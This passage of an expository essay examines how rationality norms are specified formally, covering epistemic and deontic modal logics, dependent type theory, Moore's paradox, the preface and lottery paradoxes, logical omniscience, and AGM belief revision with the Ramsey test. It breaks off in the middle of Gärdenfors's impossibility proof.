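# Formal specification of rationality norms for agents: logics and typed formalisms

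## Norms of rationality, logics and types: the background

Norms of rationality are rules about how an agent's beliefs, intentions and choices ought to fit together, or ought to respond to evidence. Most people who discuss them state them in ordinary sentences, such as "don't contradict yourself" and "take the means to your ends". A formal specification restates a norm in a language with an exact grammar and exact rules of inference, so that anyone can derive its consequences and check the derivation. Most formal specifications use modal logics or type theories. Modal logics extend ordinary logic with symbols for "the agent believes that" or "rationality requires that". Type theories, which developed between mathematics and programming, give every expression a type and rule out expressions whose parts have incompatible types.

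### Epistemic and instrumental norms

An epistemic norm governs beliefs and degrees of belief. Suppose someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, and a familiar epistemic norm forbids holding them together. An instrumental norm governs the choice of means, plans and actions, given the agent's ends. Someone violates an instrumental norm if he intends to shop for groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on his bike.

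Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), where they illustrate coherence, meaning freedom from conflict among an agent's attitudes. People also call an agent irrational for a different fault, failing to respond to reasons. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race, or who believes in astrology, may have coherent attitudes even though the reasons or the evidence count against his bet or his belief.

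Of the two, coherence is much easier to formalise, because one can judge it without looking at what the attitudes are about. The encyclopedia's example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he can't sensibly keep both. Judging whether it is rational to apply to medical school, by contrast, requires looking at the applicant's chances, the costs, and what she knows about them.

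An agent's attitudes can be coherent even when her reasons don't support them, and the reverse also seems possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix the petrol with tonic coheres with everything she wants and believes, but on any theory that ties reasons to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink it. For the reverse case, perhaps her evidence permits a degree of belief of 0.61 that it will rain and also permits one of 0.4 that it won't. Holding both would be incoherent because they add up to 1.01. Cases like the second trouble philosophers who hold that incoherence is just a guarantee that at least one attitude goes against the agent's reasons.

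The norm "Take the means to your ends" needs three refinements to be precise. First, it must concern means that the agent believes *necessary*. If I intend to go to Alaska and believe that flying would get me there, I am not incoherent in declining to fly, since I may prefer the ship. Second, the agent must believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she must cause pain, and still not intend the pain, because she expects to pull the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. Third, the agent must believe that she needs to intend the means now. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork. The encyclopedia's account arrives at roughly this pattern, which is close to a formula: the agent intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not now intend that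 means.

### What a logic supplies

In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, Munindar Singh, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff divide a logic into its formulas, its proof theory (axioms and rules of inference) and its model theory, which gives the formulas their meaning.

The grammar comes first. Take some atomic sentences, p, q and so on, and add three modal operators, symbols placed before a sentence: B for "the agent believes that", I for "the agent intends that" and O for "it ought to be that" or "rationality requires that". One line then fixes what counts as a formula:

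φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | Bφ | Iφ | Oφ

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula p → q, read "if p then q", abbreviates ¬(p ∧ ¬q), so it is true whenever p is false. Operators can nest, so BBp is also a formula, meaning that the agent believes that she believes p.

With s for "he shops" and b for "he gets on the bike", the shopper's predicament is Is ∧ B(s → b) ∧ ¬Ib. The dentist's case shows that the middle part should be B(s → Ib). The two versions sound nearly alike in English, but in symbols the second has an extra I. Philosophers still disagree about where O belongs in a formula that forbids this combination of attitudes.

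Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of this approach, interprets belief using possible worlds. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which atomic sentences are true at each, and arrows between worlds. An arrow from world x to world y means that y is compatible with everything the agent believes at x. Bp is true at x exactly when p is true at every world to which an arrow leads from x. The operator O is interpreted the same way, with arrows to the worlds where everything that ought to be the case is the case. In Singh, Rao and Georgeff's version of I, the agent selects certain possible courses of events and intends whatever comes about on all of them.

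The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) matches each standard axiom to a condition on the arrows. The axioms for belief and their conditions are as follows.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | If she believes that p implies q, and believes p, she believes q | None |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | She never believes both p and not-p | Every world has an arrow leading out (serial) |
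| T | Bp → p | Whatever she believes is true | Every world has an arrow to itself (reflexive) |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | If she believes p, she believes that she does | Arrows from x to y and from y to z bring one from x to z (transitive) |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not | Arrows from x to y and from x to z bring one from y to z (Euclidean) |

Axiom T, by which whatever an agent knows or believes is true, is plausible for knowledge but untenable for belief, and many logicians take it to be what separates the two. A common logic of belief keeps K, D, 4 and 5. Axiom 5 requires a great deal of self-insight from an agent, and Hintikka rejected it for knowledge. K holds in every model of this kind, so agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, an idealisation known as logical omniscience.

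Two rules of inference turn the axioms into a system. Modus ponens leads from p and p → q to q, and necessitation leads from any theorem φ to Bφ. With these one can derive consequences that nobody put in on purpose. Consider four principles about knowledge and belief, each of which has had defenders:

- What an agent knows, she believes.
- What she believes, she believes that she knows.
- Her beliefs do not contradict one another.
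- If she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.

Suppose that she believes p without knowing it. By the second principle, she believes that she knows p. By the fourth, she knows that she does not know p, and so, by the first, she believes that she does not know p. The third principle rules out holding both beliefs. She therefore knows whatever she believes, which makes knowledge and belief equivalent. Kraus and Lehmann pointed this out in 1986, and van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles avoids this result.

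To show that a conclusion does not follow from some premises, one needs a countermodel, a described situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. A model with two worlds shows that T does not follow from K, D, 4 and 5. It is dry at w1 and raining at w2. One arrow leads from w1 to w2 and another from w2 to itself. Let p be "it is raining". The only arrow from w1 leads to w2, where p is true, so Bp is true at w1. But p is false at w1, so the agent there believes that it is raining when it isn't, and T fails. The other axioms all hold in this model, because each world has an arrow leading out, as D requires, and the arrows also meet the conditions for 4 and 5. T therefore cannot be derived from them.

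Singh, Rao and Georgeff write that modellers traditionally take the arrows for belief to be serial, symmetric and Euclidean, and add reflexivity only for knowledge. But the first three conditions already imply reflexivity, as the same two worlds show. By symmetry, the arrow from w1 to w2 has a return arrow from w2 to w1. The Euclidean condition covers any two arrows out of the same world, including one arrow counted twice, so applying it to the return arrow gives an arrow from w1 to itself. Seriality gives every world an outgoing arrow, so the argument works for every world in any model. T therefore holds, which makes every belief true. Presumably "symmetric" should have been "transitive".

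### What a type theory supplies

A type classifies expressions and sets rules for building and using them. Simple types are familiar from programming: truth values, numbers, lists of numbers. A compiler that checks these types will reject an attempt to multiply a number by a list. In *Great expectations* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, Bradley Saul points out that simple types cannot express many constraints, such as that a probability lies between 0 and 1 or that a correlation matrix is symmetric. Dependent types, which Per Martin-Löf developed in papers from the 1970s on, can express these constraints because they can refer to values.

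Suppose the shopper can be in one of two states, at home or at the shop. At home he can ride or wait, and at the shop he can buy or ride back. A policy assigns an action to every state. With simple types one would declare

`policy : State → Action`

and the checker would happily accept a policy of buying groceries while at home, since buying is an action. With dependent types one declares instead

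`policy : (x : State) → Available x`

which reads: for each state x, the policy returns an action available in x. "Buy" belongs to the type `Available shop` and not to `Available home`, so a plan that names it at home does not type-check. The programmer learns of the mistake before anything runs.

*Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (Matthew Fuchs, 2025) applies the idea to access control, the rules about who may do what in a computer system. One sample rule forbids children under 13 from watching PG-13 videos unless a parent grants permission. Fuchs writes such rules as types in Agda, a dependently typed language, so that code granting a forbidden request fails to compile. The paper is about security rather than rational choice, but types can exclude actions that are unavailable in a state in the same way that they exclude actions forbidden by a rule.

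Martin-Löf's theory has a second use, which mathematicians care about more. One can read a proposition as a type and its proofs as the members of that type. A proof of "p and q" is then a pair, one proof of each. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "for every x, P(x)" is a function that takes each x to a proof of P(x), which is the same form as the dependent policy above. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a program of the right type. Saul's paper is such a program. It defines drawing three items from five, two of them marked, and the checker confirms that the chance of getting exactly one marked item is 6/10. Languages of this kind usually require every function to terminate, because a function that ran forever could be given any type and so "prove" anything.

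### Proof assistants and the specification gap

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, Agda and Idris use dependent types, while the most widely used version of Isabelle uses a logic built on simple types. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows, by the system's rules, from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A human referee can give much less assurance about a long proof.

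Type checking does not establish that the definitions are the right ones. If the programmer carelessly lists "buy" among the actions available at home, the checker will accept a plan to buy something at home. It will also accept a policy of riding to the shop and back forever without buying anything, because the type requires only that each action be available. Assumptions can also introduce errors. Agda lets an author mark a statement as a postulate, which is accepted without proof. Fuchs recommends this for data from outside the program, since it at least separates what someone has proved from what someone has assumed. But a postulate can be false. Saul requires the numbers in his theory to obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic, which excludes floating-point numbers unless the user postulates that they comply. Rounding makes that postulate false, but the checker would still accept it.

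The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what its author intended. No proof checker can close it, because the checker has only the formal statement to work with. Singh, Rao and Georgeff describe the gap as a well-known caveat about logic in general and distinguish two sources. Sometimes the informal meanings were already inconsistent, and formalising them removes a harmful ambiguity. At other times a nuance is hard to capture, and one has to decide whether it was worth keeping. I would add that it is often hard to tell which of the two has happened in a given case.

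### Four questions, with a first case

To keep both the gains and the gap in view when someone formalises a norm, we can ask what the norm was in ordinary words, how its author formalised it, what error was found, and what stayed undetected. The oldest formal logic of "ought", published by the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally in 1926, is a good case to try these questions on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* traces its history in detail.

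In ordinary words, one of Mally's basic laws was that if something ought to be, and it rationally implies something else, then the second thing ought to be as well. Another was that at least one thing, U, ought to be unconditionally. A third was that U does not require its own negation.

Mally formalised "implies" with the arrow of ordinary logic. If we write O for his exclamation mark and leave out a condition that he allowed for, the first law becomes (OA ∧ (A → C)) → OC. The second is OU, and the third is ¬(U → O¬U), which is true exactly when U is true and O¬U is false.

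The error can be derived in a few lines. Let C be any fact. Since C is true, U → C is true as well, and since U ought to be, the first law yields OC, so every fact ought to be. Conversely, suppose that A ought to be but is not the case. Since A is false, A → ¬U is true, so the first law yields O¬U, which the third law excludes. Hence whatever ought to be is the case. Together these give A ↔ OA. Karl Menger published this result in 1939 and observed that one could therefore insert or delete the sign for "ought" anywhere without changing anything. The encyclopedia's example shows the fault. If John has stolen, he ought to go to jail; John is ill and would in fact die there; so, by Mally's law, John ought to die. The informal law concerns rational implication, whereas the arrow requires only that the first thing not happen without the second.

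Mally came close to seeing that his axioms imply A ↔ OA. He derived several theorems that he called surprising, and defended them as truths about "correct willing". But he misread one that says logical truth ought to be, paraphrasing it as "the facts ought to be the case", which is a different and much stronger formula. A proof assistant would have accepted a proof of A ↔ OA, because it does follow from the axioms. A person still had to ask whether it followed, and then notice that no one means this by "ought".

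Later logicians replaced Mally's laws with K and D for the operator O, a system known as standard deontic logic. The two worlds from the rain example show that it avoids the collapse. Let p now be "the debt is paid", false at w1 and true at w2. At w1 the debt ought to be paid but is not, so Op → p fails. Since it is not true at w1 that the debt ought to be unpaid, ¬p → O¬p fails too. However, by necessitation, every logical truth ought to be the case, and Gabriel Uzquiano, in the course notes *Deontic Logic*, finds it difficult to say in what sense a logical truth could be obligatory. Reading Op only as "p follows from what the norms require" removes the oddity, but it also loses part of the original meaning of "ought".

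## The logic of belief: Moore's paradox, the preface and logical omniscience

The axioms K and D, which replaced Mally's laws for "ought", are also the core of Hintikka's logic of belief. Applied to belief, they express a seemingly modest norm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* splits in two. An agent ought to believe whatever her beliefs logically imply, and she ought to avoid logically inconsistent beliefs.

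K and necessitation imply that an agent believes whatever follows logically from her beliefs, a property logicians call closure. Suppose she believes p and q, which together imply r. Then p → (q → r) is a theorem, so by necessitation she believes it, and two applications of K give Br. The same argument works for longer lists of premises.

D, together with closure, covers the second half. D alone forbids only believing a sentence together with its negation, and beliefs can be inconsistent without containing such a pair. For example, it allows someone to believe that Ann is at the museum or the concert, that she is not at the museum, and that she is not at the concert. The first two beliefs imply that Ann is at the concert, so an agent with closed beliefs believes that as well, and D then rules out the third.

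Hintikka also adopted axiom 4, Bp → BBp. Páez, in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, traces the axiom to Hintikka's reading of "compatible with everything she believes", on which anything compatible with an agent's beliefs could be true while she still held all of them. Suppose she believes p. If her not believing p were compatible with her beliefs, there would be a possible situation in which she both believes p and doesn't. No such situation is possible, so her beliefs exclude her not believing p, which means she believes that she believes p. The resulting system is called KD4.

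### Moore's paradox

In the 1940s G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining but I don't believe it", although the sentence may be true. The oddity disappears if the person changes ("but he doesn't believe it"), if the tense changes ("but I didn't believe it"), or if the speaker only supposes the sentence instead of asserting it. An ordinary contradiction remains contradictory under all these changes.

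Hintikka tested the belief for consistency instead of the sentence. The formula p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent, but B(p ∧ ¬Bp) leads to a contradiction in KD4 in a few lines.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(p ∧ ¬Bp) | Assumption |
| 2 | Bp | Line 1, by K and necessitation, since a conjunction implies its first half |
| 3 | B¬Bp | Line 1, in the same way, for the second half |
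| 4 | BBp | Line 2, by axiom 4 |
| 5 | ¬B¬Bp | Line 4, by D |

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Hintikka concluded that the sentence is "necessarily unbelievable by the speaker", which explains why other people can believe it about her.

Axiom 4 cannot be dropped without a replacement, because K and D alone do not rule out believing Moore's sentence. Take three worlds, with an arrow from w1 to w2, another from w2 to w3, and a third from w3 to itself. It is raining at w2 and dry at w3. At w2, it is raining and the agent believes that it is dry, so she does not believe that it is raining. Since w2 is the only world she considers possible at w1, she believes Moore's sentence there. Every world has an outgoing arrow, as D requires, but the arrows are not transitive, so axiom 4 can fail.

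Páez would nevertheless drop axiom 4, because "Mary believes that it is raining but she does not believe that she believes it" may be true of Mary, and the axiom makes it a contradiction. Páez replaces the axiom with Bp → ¬B¬Bp, meaning that if she believes p, she does not believe that she doesn't believe p. Lines 2 and 3 violate this directly.

Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, would also do without axiom 4, but for a different reason. Rieger thinks failing to notice one's own beliefs is more like bad eyesight than irrationality. The problem with a Moorean belief is that it can't be true once someone holds it. Rieger therefore looks for the weakest addition to K and D that excludes such beliefs, and finds B¬Bp → ¬Bp (if an agent believes that she doesn't believe p, then she doesn't). A theorem shows that the logics extending KD that contain this axiom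 are exactly the ones that exclude every belief in a proposition that is consistent but cannot be true if believed.

Páez thinks that adding an axiom that just denies Moorean belief is ad hoc, and prefers to revise the reading of "compatible". But the revised reading gives an axiom that is the contrapositive of the first, so the two are equivalent and the disagreement is about why the axiom holds.

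A smaller problem is that Páez lists modus ponens as the only rule of inference. Without necessitation, the agent need not believe the tautology (p ∧ ¬Bp) → p, so line 2 no longer follows. An agent who believed only Moore's sentence would then satisfy every axiom on the list. Páez's own proof uses conditions on worlds, which do yield line 2, so the missing rule is presumably an oversight.

Because its axiom is weaker, Rieger's logic allows an agent to believe "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining", which sounds almost as bad as Moore's original sentence. Rieger admits this. KD4 rules the belief out, since applying axiom 4 twice takes Bp to BBBp.

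Two other introspection axioms are less successful. In 1994 Jane Heal proposed to solve the paradox with BBp → Bp, under which anyone who believes that she believes something does believe it. This excludes a related sentence, "It is raining and I believe that it isn't", but, as Mitchell Green and John Williams later observed, not Moore's own. Axiom 5, under which an agent who lacks a belief believes that she lacks it, fails to exclude Moore's sentence when added to K and D. It also makes her conceited, meaning that for any p, she believes that if she believes p, then p is true. If she believes p, she also believes the weaker claim Bp → p. If she doesn't, then by axiom 5 she believes ¬Bp, which implies Bp → p.

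### The preface and the lottery

David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) concerns a careful writer who believes every claim in her book but says in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. She has good evidence for the claims and for the statement in the preface, but they cannot all be true.

Some numbers help. Let the book make 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.63. Now consider three norms:

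- **Consistency:** never believe both p and not-p.
- **Conjunction:** if you believe p and believe q, believe "p and q".
- **High probability:** believe p if its probability is at least 0.99, and otherwise don't.

High probability requires her to believe each of the 100 claims. Conjunction then requires her to believe that all 100 are true. High probability forbids that belief, because its probability is 0.37, far below 0.99.

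One could weaken High probability so that 0.99 is enough for belief but not required. This works for this book, since the agent doesn't have to believe it contains a mistake when the probability of one is 0.63. It fails for a book with 459 claims, where the probability of a mistake also passes 0.99. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox produces the same contradiction without the long book. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. The agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, and by Conjunction she believes that they all will. She is also certain that one will win, so her beliefs violate Consistency. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in a lottery with 1,000 tickets.

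If Consistency requires that all of her beliefs could be true together, her beliefs about the lottery violate it even without Conjunction. Giving up Conjunction therefore preserves only the weaker requirement that she never believe both a sentence and its negation. Kyburg and David Christensen, among others, accept this and allow a rational agent's beliefs to be jointly inconsistent. The drawback of their view shows up in arguments with many premises, since someone may believe every lemma in a long proof and see that the theorem follows, yet not be rationally required to believe the theorem.

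Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran offer a replacement for consistency. Roughly, a set of beliefs passes their test if no alternative set is at least as accurate in every possible world and more accurate in some. The lottery beliefs pass because the agent is wrong only about the winning ticket, and switching her opinion on any ticket would add an error unless that ticket won.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory (2013) instead keeps closure and changes the threshold, which depends on the agent's probabilities and on how finely she divides up the possibilities. She may believe that her own ticket won't win if that is the only question she considers, but she has to suspend judgement on each ticket if she distinguishes all 100 possible winners. Her beliefs about one ticket therefore depend on whether she is thinking about the others, which is an uncomfortable result.

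The remaining option, which many philosophers find the most natural, is to work only with degrees of belief. The author is 0.99 sure of each claim and 0.37 sure that all of them are true, which satisfies the laws of probability. Richard Jeffrey wanted to give up talk of outright belief, but Gilbert Harman doubted that ordinary people have numerical degrees of belief.

In Hintikka's logic one can't reject Conjunction alone, because necessitation and K yield it from the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)). Rieger concedes that the preface gives a reason to doubt K even for an ideal agent. Hintikka's solution to Moore's paradox would survive the loss of K, even though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* reports that many philosophers find Moore's paradox inside the preface paradox. Lines 2 and 3 of the proof draw a conclusion from a single belief, so they need only a much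 weaker rule, that an agent who believes one thing believes whatever it alone implies. High probability never conflicts with this rule, because a proposition is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

### Believing every theorem

Even an agent who drew conclusions from only one belief at a time would be logically omniscient, which no human is. By necessitation, she would believe every theorem of logic, including those that no one will ever prove. If she believed the conjunction of a few axioms, she would also believe every consequence of it. None of the repairs to axioms 4 and 5 affects this, because a theorem is true at every possible world and therefore at every world the agent's arrows lead to.

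Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start, writing that it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that a person knows q merely because q follows from something he knows. He first responded by changing the vocabulary. If someone knows the axioms of a theory but denies a remote consequence, Hintikka called his position "indefensible", meaning that a sufficiently patient critic could argue him out of it. He avoided "inconsistent" because in everyday use it suggests dishonesty or stupidity. Roderick Chisholm and others objected that this still attributes the fault to the proposition denied, when it lies in the person's limited powers.

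Hintikka's second answer, in 1975, was to add impossible worlds. If the agent's arrows may lead to a world where p and p → q are true and q is false, she can believe the first two without believing the third. But any logical rule can fail at such worlds. If we admit all of them, no principle about belief holds, not even that someone who believes "p and q" believes p. If we admit only some, we must justify the selection, which raises the original question again. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's answers fail. On Jago's account, Max Cresswell's rival approach does better once amended, but it then becomes a theory on which knowledge is a relation to sentences, which defenders of possible worlds have usually wanted to avoid.

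Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1987, keeps the possible worlds and adds an awareness condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic, the original knowledge operator now represents implicit knowledge, and an agent knows something explicitly if she knows it implicitly and is aware of it. The same distinction applies to belief. An agent may believe the axioms of arithmetic explicitly but some distant theorem only implicitly, because she has never thought of the theorem.

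Whether awareness solves the problem of logical omniscience depends on what it means to be aware of a sentence. If it only means having the concepts in the sentence, then anyone who has the concepts of arithmetic explicitly believes every consequence of the axioms, and the problem remains. If awareness can be any list of sentences, the modeller can fit any pattern of belief, but the logic no longer explains why a person who sees one consequence misses another.

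A third approach models the reasoning itself. In Kurt Konolige's 1986 deduction model, an agent has a stock of sentences and a possibly incomplete set of inference rules, and she believes what she can derive with those rules. Related systems count steps, so that if she believes p and p → q at one step, she believes q at the next. This is much closer to what finite reasoners do, but it makes belief depend on wording. Without the right rule, an agent might believe "p and q" but not "q and p". It is also hard to derive a norm from such a model, because any limit on the number of steps that rationality requires seems arbitrary.

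Logical induction answers the related question of how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim that she has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. They treat her probabilities as market prices for shares in sentences, where a share pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices change from day to day as a slow, reliable process produces proofs. They must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This requirement is related to the older argument that incoherent probabilities expose a person to sure betting losses.

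Prices that meet this requirement converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of each new theorem is eventually close to 1 on the day the program lists it, even when its proof is far too long to have appeared by then. For a remote digit of π that no quick method can predict, the probability that it is a 7 should settle near one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the requirement, but it is much too slow to use. All these guarantees concern the long run. On any particular day the reasoner's probabilities may be incoherent, and the theory gives no bound on how incoherent they can be.

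### Does logic say what to believe?

Hintikka's axioms describe an ideal believer and contain no "ought", so it takes a further argument to show how they bear on what real people should believe. Harman doubted that there was much of a connection. He argued that logic is about implication, which is a relation between propositions, while reasoning is about inference, in which a person changes her beliefs.

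Suppose that she believes it is past six, and that the shop is shut if it is past six. Then she sees customers going in. Her beliefs imply that the shop is shut, but she would be foolish to infer it. She should give up one of the beliefs she started with, and logic is silent on which. (How to choose is the business of theories of belief revision.)

There are other objections to the norm that we ought to believe what our beliefs imply. John Broome pointed out that because every proposition implies itself, this norm means we ought to believe whatever we already believe, however carelessly we came by it. Harman added that a person who believes she is wearing blue socks would be wasting her time by concluding that either she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. No one can be obliged to believe a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The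 preface paradox raises another objection.

In 2004 John MacFarlane turned the dispute into a search. A bridge principle has the form "if these premises imply this conclusion, then such-and-such holds of the agent's attitudes to them". MacFarlane varied it in three ways:

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| The strength of the norm | She ought to; she may; she has a reason to |
| What it asks for | To believe the conclusion; only not to disbelieve it |
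| What the norm governs | Her attitude to the conclusion; the whole "if she believes the premises, then…"; each half of it separately |

Combining the options gives eighteen principles. The shop example is a counterexample to the naive one, "if she believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion". It is not a counterexample if "ought" governs the whole conditional, because she can then comply by giving up a premise. A principle that requires her only not to disbelieve the conclusion lets her ignore the pigs, but it also lets her believe p and p → q, consider q, and keep an open mind about it.

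The long proof is still a problem. One can restrict the principle to implications the agent knows about, but then, as MacFarlane noticed, the less logic an agent knows, the freer she is to believe what she likes.

The preface paradox remains a problem for every version with a strict "ought" to believe or not to disbelieve. MacFarlane accepts that the author ought not to disbelieve the conjunction of her claims and also ought to admit that one of them is false, so she violates an obligation whatever she does. Others say that she has only a reason to believe the conjunction, which, unlike an "ought", can be outweighed, and that she has a better reason to be modest. This view seems too lenient about flat contradictions, because someone who believes p and p → q but rejects q seems to have done something worse than ignore a reason.

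Hartry Field departed from the catalogue by putting the constraint on degrees of belief. If n premises imply a conclusion, an agent's confidence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of her confidences in the premises, minus (n − 1). Equivalently, her doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. With 10 premises at 0.99 each, the minimum is 9.9 − 9 = 0.9. With 100 premises it is 99 − 99 = 0, so the author of the preface may give the conjunction of her claims as little credence as she likes. This minimum cannot be raised without adding assumptions, because in the lottery the conjunction does have probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the norm now comes entirely from probability theory, leaving logic with no independent role.

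Niko Kolodny questions whether there are any norms of pure coherence. He argues that if someone believes both p and not-p, the evidence fails to support at least one of those beliefs, which is already a fault. Demanding coherence as well would be a fetish for "psychic tidiness". Broome replies that Kolodny assumes the evidence never leaves someone free to hold either of two conflicting beliefs. *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* also starts from norms about belief, but uses them to recover a role for logic. It builds possible-world models that combine logical consequence, belief, knowledge and "ought", and works out which bridge principles follow from norms that we have separate reasons to accept.

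Part of the disagreement may be about what a norm is for. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that the two sides fail to separate directives that guide a person's own reasoning, standards for evaluating beliefs from outside, and grounds for praise or blame. Harman's points about clutter and endless proofs count against closure as a directive. They count little against Hintikka's axioms as a standard of evaluation, because a standard can rank one set of beliefs above another even if nobody can meet it. The preface is harder to set aside in this way, because its author's inconsistency doesn't come from a lack of time or ability. If she gave up her belief that the book contains an error in order to become consistent, most of us would think her less rational than before.

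## Belief revision and conditionals: norms that cannot all hold

When the shopper saw customers going into a shop she believed was shut, she had to give up a belief, but logic didn't determine which one. She could get some guidance from the familiar norm that one should give up as little as possible when learning something.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard specification of this norm in 1985, in a theory now known by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the theory to their earlier work on changes in legal codes and on conditional sentences. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, G, that contains everything that follows from it. This is closure again, which Isaac Levi makes easier to accept by reading G as what the agent is committed to believing. Expanding G by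 p, written G+p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Revising G by p, written G\*p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Three requirements on revision matter most for what follows.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | She believes what she has just learned | p ∈ G\*p |
| Consistency | Her new beliefs are consistent, provided that p is | If p is consistent, so is G\*p |
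| Preservation | If p does not conflict with her beliefs, she keeps them all | If ¬p ∉ G, then G ⊆ G\*p |

Preservation follows from vacuity, a stronger AGM postulate under which G\*p equals G+p whenever p is compatible with G. The remaining basic postulates require that G\*p be closed, that it contain nothing outside G+p, and that logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. Two supplementary postulates govern learning "p and q".

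### Revising three beliefs by hand

Suppose the shopper has three beliefs, along with everything they imply:

- It is past six.
- If it is past six, the shop is shut.
- The shop sells bread.

If she learns that it is raining, preservation applies: rain conflicts with none of her three beliefs, so she keeps them all and adds a fourth. But if she sees customers going in, she learns that the shop is open, and her first two beliefs imply that it isn't. The usual AGM construction then has two steps, which the Levi identity combines: G\*p = (G ÷ ¬p) + p, where ÷ stands for contraction, the removal of a sentence. She first removes "The shop is shut", which requires dropping the first belief or the second, and then adds "The shop is open". She will conclude that it is not yet six if she drops the first, or that the shop is open late if she drops the second. The postulates permit either choice, or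 dropping both and suspending judgement about the time. Gärdenfors proposed that she decide by ranking her beliefs, with general laws usually above single facts because they explain more.

She should keep her belief that the shop sells bread, but the postulates don't require it. Since she believes that the shop is shut, closure commits her to believing that either it is shut or it sells no bread. The postulates allow her to keep this disjunction and give up her belief that the shop sells bread. Adding the news that the shop is open then commits her to believing that it sells no bread. A cruder policy also satisfies all the postulates: whenever news conflicts with her beliefs, she discards them all and keeps only the news and its consequences. The specification is therefore strict about compatible news but very lenient about conflicting news, where a norm of giving up as little as possible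 is most needed.

One repair, which Rohit Parikh began in 1999, adds postulates that protect beliefs irrelevant to the news. Another replaces the closed set with a belief base, a list of the beliefs the agent holds independently. "It is shut or sells no bread" isn't on the shopper's list, so every minimal way of removing the conflict with the news keeps the shopper's belief about bread.

### The Ramsey test

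Revision also seems to explain when people accept conditionals. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in a footnote, which *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) quotes: two people who argue about "If p will q?", and who are both in doubt about p, are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". In 1968 Robert Stalnaker extended this to people who believe that p is false, and who must therefore adjust their other beliefs to make room for it. The result is the Ramsey test: accept "if p then q" exactly when revising by p would lead you to accept q. If we write the conditional as p > q and let it belong to belief sets like any other sentence, the test becomes:

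p > q ∈ G if and only if q ∈ G\*p

Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives the example "If the butler did not do it, then the gardener did". Under the Ramsey test, an agent should accept this conditional if, on learning that the butler was innocent, the agent would reasonably conclude that the gardener was guilty. The test suits indicative conditionals like this one much better than subjunctive ones. An agent can accept it without accepting the subjunctive "If the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have", which suggests that the gardener was waiting for a chance.

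### Gärdenfors's theorem

In *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986), Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test conflicts with the postulates. He first showed that the test makes revision monotonic, meaning that if G ⊆ H, then G\*p ⊆ H\*p. In other words, if one agent believes everything another does, this remains true after both learn p.

1. Suppose that G ⊆ H, and let q be any sentence in G\*p.
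2. By the Ramsey test, p > q is in G.
3. Everything in G is also in H, so p > q is in H.
4. By the Ramsey test again, q is in H\*p.

The second half shows that monotonicity conflicts with the postulates. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of the butler, the gardener and the cook committed a murder, but has no idea which. If she learns that the cook is innocent, she reaches a belief set G, and if she learns instead that the gardener is innocent, she reaches H. If she learns both, in either order, she reaches J and believes that the butler did it. Each piece of news is compatible with what she believed when it arrived, so by vacuity she simply adds it. J therefore contains everything in G and everything in H.

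Now let n be the sentence "The butler is innocent", and revise all three belief sets by n.

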